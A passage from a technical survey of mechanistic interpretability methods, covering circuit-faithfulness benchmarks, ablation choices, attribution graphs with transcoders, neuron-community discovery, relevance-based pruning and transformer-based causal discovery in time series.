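The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which supplied the comparison of component rankings in the previous section, also has a measure that penalises circuits for exaggerating the answer. It averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of every size:

$$\int_0^1\big|1-\text{faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ contains a proportion $k$ of the model's edges. Zero is the best score. The learned order of components, with its average area of 2.06 in the earlier comparison, would score at least 1.06.

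The table gives the results Arora and colleagues report for Llama 3.1. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the two science columns come from a set of school science questions.

| Method | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
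| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

On average, RelP only tied with ordinary attribution patching on the benchmark, although Arora and colleagues call it the best attribution method there. They also reported the best of several RelP variants. Scoring edges instead of nodes made far more difference than changing the backward rules. That may be why attribution patching does so much better here than in the earlier comparison, which ranked whole components.

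### Changing the ablation

The same circuit can get different scores under different ablations. Suppose component A adds 3 to the preference for "are" when the subject is plural and subtracts 3 when it is singular, while component B adds 1 on every prompt. A proposed circuit contains only A, and the prompt has a plural subject.

| Ablation | Everything ablated | Only A intact | Full model | Faithfulness |
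|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Activations from the singular prompt | −2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

Only zero ablation removes B's constant contribution, so a circuit can omit B without lowering its score under the other two ablations. A high score under those two doesn't show whether the circuit includes the mechanisms that all the prompts share.

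Arora and colleagues compared mean and zero ablation on circuits found without paired prompts. With both types of ablation, MLP activations gave the smallest circuits and RelP did better than integrated gradients, which suggests the ranking of methods is fairly robust. The comparison is weaker evidence about the figure of 200 neurons, which comes from paired prompts and mean ablation.

On the MIB benchmark, attribution patching's error rose from 0.08 to 0.15 when researchers scored edges against average activations instead of activations from a second prompt. The benchmark also ablates with activations from second prompts, so part of a good score may come from using the same kind of replacement to find the circuit and to test it.

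### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues tested whether neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reveal intermediate steps of reasoning. They gave the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could in principle answer this by first recalling Texas and then its capital, Austin.

They attributed the sum of the five highest logits to individual neurons and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of it, except for 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Using automatically written descriptions of these neurons, they picked 23 and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

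They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if the group represents the intermediate step. Across the whole set of questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

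These interventions are good evidence that the groups affect the answer roughly as their labels suggest. They do not show that the 23 neurons are a complete account, because the researchers selected neurons with meaningful descriptions and chose a strength for each intervention. Explaining the sum of five logits can also miss neurons that help decide between the five answers. For example, a neuron that raises the logit for "Austin" by 1 and lowers one of the other four by 1 contributes nothing to the sum.

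### Attribution graphs on a replacement model

The capitals task comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a related method. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) also builds a linear version of the model for one prompt, but first replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider network trained to imitate an MLP with only a few active features at a time (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

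The transcoder's imitation is imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitations, as error nodes. They also hold attention weights and normalisation divisors at their observed values, as CP-LRP does. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ then has the weight

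$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them. A feature that receives 3 from another feature, 1.5 from a token and −0.5 from an error node has a total input of 4.

The resulting model, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is little evidence that the graph is right. The output would match even if the transcoder reconstructed nothing, and the graph's only internal nodes would then be error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops wherever they dominate. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

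A full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating each node's influence on the output along all paths and removing the least influential nodes. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%.

### Testing the graphs by intervention

Since an exact match on one prompt is guaranteed, the informative test is whether the graph predicts the effects of changing features. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit and another computes the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the "ends in 6" features changed only the last digit of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, from 95 to 98, as the graph predicts.

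Ameisen and colleagues also measured this agreement across pairs of features, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's influence score and the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged most. The graphs are therefore better evidence of which features influence each other over a few layers than of the size of an effect at the output.

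Some of the checks in the case studies are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and used the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also kept the attention weights fixed during these interventions, so the checks could not detect effects that features have by changing where the model attends.

Ablating one feature at a time also leaves most features unranked. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most single-feature ablations in cross-layer transcoders have no measurable effect. On average, only about 185 features per graph had an effect in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. RelP and two other gradient-based methods can rank the rest, and the differences between the three methods largely disappeared for circuits of 400 or more features.

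### Why cross-layer transcoders may skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's activations and still represent the wrong computation. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show this with a small network whose workings they set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

$$(a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (c\ \mathrm{XOR}\ d).$$

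XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network's first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. When Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on this network, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table, and produced the final answer directly. Cutting the connection between the layers of the real network destroys the answer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the intermediate step.

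The training objective favours this shortcut because it penalises each active feature in proportion to the length of its concatenated output vectors. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of $\sqrt{4}=2$, while four separate features that each write one of these vectors have a total length of 4, so skipping steps incurs a smaller penalty than representing them.

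The evidence from real models is more tentative. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. When Gemma-2-2B predicted the word "sell" in the MIT software licence, the per-layer transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling". The features also worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested that the model had only memorised the text.

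Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the cross-layer graph could be the correct one. They suggest penalising each layer's output vector separately, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how features were distributed across layers.

Standard quality scores would not resolve this question. A multi-laboratory review with contributions by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath finds that cross-layer transcoders generally do better than per-layer ones on the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes. But a shortcut also raises this score, because a shorter path has fewer places where errors can enter. A better test, which worked on the small network, is to cut the connection between two layers and see whether the behaviour persists.

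### What fixed attention weights hide

Graphs that hold attention weights fixed show what information a head moved but not why it attended there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Small models are known to do this with induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current word and attend to the word that followed it. The graph only has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, so it does not show that the first "Aunt" is the reason for attending to "Sally".

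Suppose a head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.95, and the value from "Sally" would add 4 to the logit at full weight. The edge from "Sally" is then 3.8, and the edge from the first "Aunt" is zero. If replacing the first "Aunt" with "Uncle" lowered the weight on "Sally" to 0.1, the contribution from "Sally" would fall by 3.4, to 0.4. The graph attributes none of that drop to the first "Aunt".

The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but left out how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

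Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits have the same gap, because their version of RelP also treats attention weights as constants. A neuron that matters mainly through its effect on attention weights would get a low relevance score and be left out of the circuit. The faithfulness test would reveal the omission, because the ablations run the original model, in which attention weights can change.

Attention weights are hard to explain for the same reason as in forward decomposition, because an attention logit is a sum over pairs of query parts and key parts. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important term would pair a query part for "the current word is Aunt" with a key part for "the previous word was Aunt". AttnLRP gives each part a relevance score summed over all the pairs it belongs to, so the scores would show that both parts mattered but not that the match between them did.

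Several later methods keep the pairs or simplify them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces both attention and the MLPs with interpretable components, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, so that high attention arises when a query and a key align in one of them. As with transcoders, replacing attention leaves open whether the substitute computes its answer in the same way as the original.

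### Grouping and describing the nodes

Even a pruned circuit can have hundreds of nodes, and researchers have mostly sorted and labelled them by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this for the neuron circuits described above. It scores how much each prompt token contributed to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the top output logits, then groups neurons that have similar scores on both.

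The system measures each similarity by the cosine of the angle between the lists, sets negative values to zero and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, while 0.9 and −0.8 give zero. As a result, neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions tend to end up in different groups. With 16 groups on the capitals task, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method.

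A language model then writes several descriptions of each group. A second model predicts the group's scores from each description alone, and the system keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the actual scores. On eight groups that people had assembled, the automatic descriptions had average correlations of 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for a human expert's. The comparison is tilted toward the automatic descriptions because each was the best of 20 attempts.

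On the Dallas question, the model at first gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting a group for the first token of capital cities to zero made "Texas" the top answer. Setting any one of most other groups to zero had little effect.

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to study a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medication advice. They compared each group's relevance with the rate of harmful answers across more than 150 variants of the prompt. Then they intervened on the original prompt, which produced harmful answers 28% of the time. The table uses ADAG's labels.

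| Group | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers with group set to zero | Harmful answers with group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

Setting either of the first two groups to zero changed the rate in the direction its correlation suggests, but for the other three the rate moved in the opposite direction. "Medication safety deflection" looked like a safeguard, both from its label and because it had more relevance on prompts that produced fewer harmful answers, but removing it eliminated the harmful answers.

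## Combining many prompts into a global graph of the model

Circuits and attribution graphs describe what a model does on one prompt or a set of similar prompts. A global graph is meant to hold across many kinds of input, so researchers have to combine scores from many prompts. The result depends on whether the model uses the same components across prompts and on the rule for combining the scores.

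### Why one prompt's graph may fail on another

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]". The circuits fell into two groups according to their prompts' templates. Circuits in the same group shared many edges, while circuits from different groups shared almost none. In one case, a circuit chosen to make the model favour plural verbs on one prompt made it favour singular verbs on another.

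The same components can do different work on different prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced what causes each attention head to attend where it does on indirect-object prompts. The circuits clustered by the order of the two names in GPT-2 small and by smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M. Heads received different signals in different clusters, so a graph whose only nodes are whole heads could merge two mechanisms into one.

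But different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The circuits varied with how common the tokens were, but they also varied when the researchers repeated the search with tokens of the same frequency. Edges found only for one frequency band also helped on the others, and the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The same tests did detect the difference when the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules.

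These results are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the tokens, while Wu and colleagues changed the sentence structure. But they weaken the case against a shared agreement circuit, because that case rests mostly on low overlap. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would settle the question.

### Rules for combining scores

Suppose component A contributes +2 to the output on half the prompts and −2 on the rest. Component B contributes +1 on every prompt, and C contributes +4 on a quarter of the prompts and 0 on the rest. The last column gives the number of prompts on which a component has one of the two largest scores in absolute value.

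| Component | Scores on four prompts | Mean | Mean absolute score | Prompts in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +2, −2, −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | +4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's mean score makes it look irrelevant, although A affects the output on every prompt. This can happen in practice because the usual procedure, as Wu and colleagues describe it, averages the signed scores and then ranks the averages by absolute value.

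Sometimes the cancellation comes from the choice of output. If A detects plural subjects and the output is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", the sign of A's score flips when the subject changes between singular and plural. If the output were instead the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one, A would score +2 every time. If a component's scores still differ in sign after that change, it really helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

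The mean absolute score keeps A, but it prevents errors from canceling across prompts. A component with a true contribution of zero and random errors of ±0.5 scores 0.5 regardless of the number of prompts. The absolute score also doesn't distinguish components that support the answer from those that oppose it.

Neither average can tell B from C. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, offer a rule that can. Their tool edits one fact in a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and looks for features whose role in the attribution graph changes. It can pool a feature's scores $\Phi(p)$ over $m$ phrasings of the fact with a power mean:

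$$\Big(\frac1m\sum_p\Phi(p)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}.$$

Setting $\rho=\tfrac12$ favors features that recur, so B would score 1 and C only 0.25. Setting $\rho=2$ favors strong effects on any one phrasing, so C would score 2 while B would still score 1. (This example omits the tool's first step, which divides each prompt's scores by their median.) The tool also discards any feature whose activation rises on some phrasings and falls on others, so it could lose a component like A. Friedman and Song released this pooling tool without evaluating it.

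Scores can also cancel within a single prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating model, sums each feature's attributions over all image positions only after building the graph. Summing earlier would leave out features whose attributions cancel across positions.

Co-occurrence scores pairs of components rather than single ones, by counting the prompts on which both rank near the top. In the table, A and B are both in the top two on three prompts, A and C on one, and B and C on none. These counts show which components rank highly on the same prompts, but not whether one influences the other.

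### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

In a model whose MLPs have been replaced by transcoders, researchers can also read connections directly from the weights. A feature $s$ in a cross-layer transcoder always writes the same vectors $d_{s,\ell}$ to the layers $\ell$ above it, scaled by its activation, and a later feature $t$ always reads the same direction $e_t$. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight between them as

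$$V_{st}=\Big(\sum_{\ell}d_{s,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t,$$

where the sum covers the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads. If $s$ writes (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) and $t$ reads the direction (2, 1), the virtual weight is $(1.5,0.5)\cdot(2,1)=3.5$. Multiplying it by the activation of $s$ gives the part of the attribution edge that travels straight along the residual stream. The part that attention moves between positions is missing, because it depends on the prompt.

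The main problem is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. In their 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games. Many of these weights connected it to features with no clear connection to games.

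Their proposed correction is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. It multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, giving more weight to cases where the target is strongly active:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two features' activations, and $\mathbb E$ is an average over a large body of text. Three possible sources for one target show what the correction does:

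| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |

The correction removes X, which is never active with the target, but it also puts Z first despite its tiny weight. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the corrected ranking depends on the text used to measure the activations. The correction also handles inhibition badly. A source that always silences its target is never active at the same time, so it gets a score of 0, like X.

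Restricting the features to a narrow task worked better. Ameisen and colleagues took 10,000 addition prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for one number fed features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and those fed features for the sum. This makes the global graph plausible, but the intervention on 36 + 59 tested that prompt's graph, not the global weights.

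### Neurons that matter together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, applied co-occurrence to Llama-3.1-8B on a much larger scale. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. At the last position of each prompt, score every MLP neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the predicted token's log probability.
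2. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
3. Connect two neurons if they appear together much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
4. Use the Leiden algorithm, which looks for densely connected groups, to divide the graph into "communities" at six levels of detail. Keep those with at most 128 neurons.
5. Test the communities by intervention on another ten million prompts.

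The third step corrects for neurons that are listed for many prompts. If two unrelated neurons are each listed for 1% of ten million prompts, they should appear together on about 1,000 by chance. The method requires a count at least eight standard deviations above chance, or about 1,250 here. With this many prompts, an excess of about 25% is therefore enough to create an edge.

The fifth step measures the effect of each intervention by KL divergence. A community explains some layers' contribution to a prediction if it passes three tests:

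- **Necessity:** setting the community's neurons in those layers to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

The last two tests leave intact a few "always on" neurons, which score highly on more than 20% of prompts. The third test matters because any community would pass the sufficiency test in layers that had no effect on the prediction.

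One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random ones usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only those six plus four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice was "essential" with the community and "crucial" without it.

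The six neurons partly duplicate one another. On 100 prompts where the community passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues kept only its members and the always-on neurons, then removed members in every combination. Removing any one member left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. Patching single neurons in that setting would have found almost nothing. A community that copies names from the prompt is less redundant, and removing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

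At least one community explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to explain at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Even then the explanation is partial, because attention and the MLPs in all other layers keep running.

Some communities also pass by chance, because the search tries thousands of them on many combinations of layers. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts for discovery, communities with shuffled members still covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. The same experiment compared eight ways of scoring neurons:

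| Score | Prompts covered (%) |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the predicted token | 9.94 |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04 |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88 |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two tokens | 8.74 |
| Gradient only | 6.31 |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output vector | 2.74 |
| Activation only | 2.72 |
| Standardised activation only | 2.53 |
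| *Shuffled communities* | 2.91 |

A neuron's activation is evidently a poor guide to whether the prediction depends on that neuron. Activation may still carry information despite the low scores, because the shuffled communities kept the neurons and layers selected using the best score.

None of the eight scores is an LRP score, so this comparison cannot show whether RelP would find better communities. It might, because RelP estimated the effects of patching whole MLP outputs much better than plain gradients did.

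The graph is also undirected. An edge between two neurons means that they often matter on the same prompts. The earlier neuron may drive the later one, or both may respond to the word "an". The interventions tested whole communities but not individual edges.

### Pooling LRP scores

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) average LRP relevance over a set of reference prompts and remove the least relevant neurons, attention heads or single weights. Using general text as the reference set gives a smaller general-purpose model, while using prompts for one task gives a circuit for that task.

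Removing half the weights from Llama-2-7B to compress it raised its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 5.48 to 7.14 when LRP was used to select the weights, and to 16.13 when the smallest weights were removed. Wanda, a simpler method based on weights and activations, did slightly better than LRP, at 6.94. On indirect-object prompts, however, LRP found smaller circuits than Wanda in the 125-million-parameter OPT model. This fits the difference between the methods, since LRP scores a weight by its contribution to a particular output and Wanda does not.

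Hatefi and colleagues also used the scores to reduce toxic text from OPT. They looked for neurons with high average relevance on 93 prompts that had produced very toxic responses and low relevance on general text. Removing 100 of these neurons, about 0.3% of those in the MLPs' first layers, lowered average toxicity without worsening perplexity. But they measured toxicity on the same 93 prompts they had used to choose the neurons, so the result does not show that the edit works on new prompts. They call such circuits "input-independent". The list of parts is the same for every input, but it depends on the reference prompts used to choose them.

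*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) uses AttnLRP to look for neurons in Llama-2-7B that are specific to one language. Le and Li collect each neuron's relevance scores over many prompts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, then compare the kurtosis of the three sets. Kurtosis is high when a few scores lie far from the rest. They select neurons whose kurtosis is high in one language and low in the others.

Kurtosis is an odd measure of importance because it ignores the scale of the scores. Component A, with scores of +2 and −2, has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A component that contributes 0.01 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the others has a kurtosis of about 98. The evidence that the selected neurons matter must therefore come from the intervention, which sets them to zero and tests the model on multiple-choice questions in each language. The table shows the percentage of correct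 answers.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Random set, same size as Chinese set | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

The Vietnamese set had its largest effect on Vietnamese, but it also lowered the English score almost as much as the English set did. The Chinese set lowered the Chinese score by only half as much as random neurons did. The tests differed in content as well as language. The English test covers school and professional subjects, while the Vietnamese one tests reading comprehension, so some of the apparent specialisation could come from the task rather than the language.

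The best evidence for specialisation comes from a second model. Le and Li removed the same set of Vietnamese neurons from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The Vietnamese score fell by 12 points and the English score by 3.

### Making the edges causal

An edge in a global graph is causal if changing its source changes its target in the way the graph predicts. To test an edge from neuron $s$ to a later neuron $t$, an experimenter could use prompts that were not used to build the graph, including some from new templates. The experimenter would replace the activation of $s$ with its value from another prompt, hold the components between the two neurons fixed, and compare the change in $t$ with the prediction. Pairs of neurons that are equally active but have no edge between them would serve as a baseline.

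Existing studies cover parts of this test. Shilov and colleagues intervene on new prompts, but on groups of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues compute directed global weights, but these still need to be tested by interventions across many prompts. Hatefi and colleagues' circuits also have directed weights, but the experiments remove many of them at once.

A test of the graph's edges must also cut the edges that the graph leaves out. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a chosen component, even if the circuit includes only one of them. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges.

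Faithfulness ratios for single prompts can also be misleading when the denominator is small. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 between two prompts and the circuit's output changes by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the error is only 0.2. Wu and colleagues traced most of their extreme scores to small denominators, so the error is worth reporting alongside the ratio.

An edge that passes on one template and fails on another could still be included in the graph, labelled with the prompts on which it holds. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit. Nobody yet has a principled way to tell in advance which prompts use the same circuit.

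## Reading a causal graph of the data from a trained transformer

A data graph describes the system that produced a transformer's training data, unlike the graphs of model components in the previous section, which describe the network itself. To build one from relevance scores, researchers train a transformer to forecast several time series together. They then score how much each past value contributed to each forecast, average the scores over many stretches of data and keep the largest as edges. Each edge has a direction and a delay, called a lag. For example, an edge might show rainfall affecting the river level two days later.

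The idea goes back to a 1969 paper by the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if adding its past to all the other recorded histories improves the forecast of the second series. A barometer's readings improve a rain forecast, but moving the needle by hand does not bring rain, so inferring causal relations from these predictive ones requires further assumptions.

### CausalFormer

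Kong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CausalFormer*, brought LRP to this task. Their transformer learns a separate set of weights over past time steps, called a convolution kernel, for every pair of series. An attention matrix then mixes the series. After training, they find the causes of each series in three steps:

1. Start with a relevance of 1 at that series' forecast and pass it back to the attention matrix and the kernels. They call their version of the proportional rule "regression relevance propagation".
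2. Multiply each relevance by the absolute size of the gradient at the same place, set negative results to zero and average over the attention heads.
3. Sort the attention scores into clusters of similar size and keep the highest clusters as causes. The largest score in a kernel gives the lag.

In the first step, biases absorb a share of the relevance. Kong and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a forecast that rests on a constant should not be attributed to another series. The second step is harder to justify, because an input that worked against a forecast is also a cause, yet it receives no relevance for that stretch of data.

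Kong and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported edges that are real) with recall (the share of real edges that the method reports). CausalFormer scored 0.68 to 0.79 on simulated systems of three or four series, 0.69 on a simplified model of the atmosphere and 0.66 on brain-scan data. It came first or tied for first on all six datasets. However, they tuned its settings for each dataset and ran the other methods with their published settings.

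The lags were much less accurate. CausalFormer gave the right lag for only 42% to 74% of the edges it found correctly, compared with 77% to 100% for an older method. *TTCD* (2026), which counts an edge as correct only if its lag is also right, reports F1 scores of 0 to 0.43 for CausalFormer on five datasets. *Transforming Causality* (2025) introduces another transformer method that raised the average F1 on the small simulated systems from 0.74 to 0.83 and got nearly all the lags right.

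Kong and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on the brain-scan data. The raw attention and kernel weights gave an F1 of 0.44, gradients alone 0.50, relevance alone 0.54, and gradients and relevance together 0.66. The scores varied too much between scans to show whether gradients or relevance works better alone. But the gain from combining them suggests that they carry different information, so one may be a poor substitute for the other.

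### When sensitivity identifies a cause

Wang and colleagues use an ordinary transformer without special causal components. It takes a window of $L$ past time steps from $p$ series and predicts the next value of each. They prove that, under four main assumptions, a suitable measure of sensitivity picks out exactly the direct causes:

- **Conditional exogeneity:** unrecorded processes may affect a series, but once its direct causes are known, they must be unrelated to all the other inputs.
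- **No same-time effects:** every cause acts at least one time step before its effect.
- **Lag coverage:** the window is long enough to include every direct cause.
- **No cancellation:** no real effect disappears because another one exactly offsets it.

Let $x_{j,t-\ell}$ be the value of series $j$ at lag $\ell$, and let $p(X_{i,t}\mid X_{<t})$ be the true distribution of the next value of series $i$, given the past. The sensitivity is

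$$H_{j,i}^{\ell}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t}\mid X_{<t})}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^2\right],$$

and the theorem states that series $j$ directly causes series $i$ at lag $\ell$ exactly when $H_{j,i}^{\ell}>0$.

The proof starts from the fact that the score, an average of squared derivatives, is zero only if the derivative is zero almost everywhere. In that case, changing the input while keeping the others fixed does not change the distribution of the next value. Conditional exogeneity guarantees this for every input that is not a direct cause, so those inputs all score zero. If a direct cause also scored zero, the next value would be independent of it given the other inputs, even though a direct edge connects them. The no-cancellation assumption rules this out, so every direct cause scores above zero.

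The theorem also needs some technical conditions, including that the inputs have a joint density. This excludes series that are exact copies of each other. If two thermometers always agree, a model can forecast equally well from either, so no measure of sensitivity can show which one matters.

In practice, Wang and colleagues use a simpler case. If the next value equals a function $f$ of its causes plus Gaussian noise with a constant variance $\sigma^2$, then

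$$\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial x_j}=\frac{y-f(x)}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},\qquad\text{so}\qquad H_j=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right].$$

The expectation on the right is the average squared gradient, or gradient energy $G_j$. A network trained to minimise squared error estimates $f$, so we can estimate $G_j$ from its gradients.

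This shortcut misses causes that change only the variance. For example, news might make a share price swing more widely without changing its average return. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, simulated systems with only such causes and trained two versions of the same model. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a real edge gets a higher score than a false one. The version trained on squared error scored 0.521, barely better than chance, while the version that also predicted the variance scored 1.000. The theorem covers both kinds of cause, but Wang and colleagues' experiments use squared error, so they can reliably detect only causes that change the mean.

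### The cut-off decides the graph

Wang and colleagues do not use squared gradients as their score. They run LRP and average the absolute relevance of each input,

$$\tilde G_j=\mathbb E\big[|R_j|\big],\qquad R_j=x_j\,\widetilde\nabla_jf,$$

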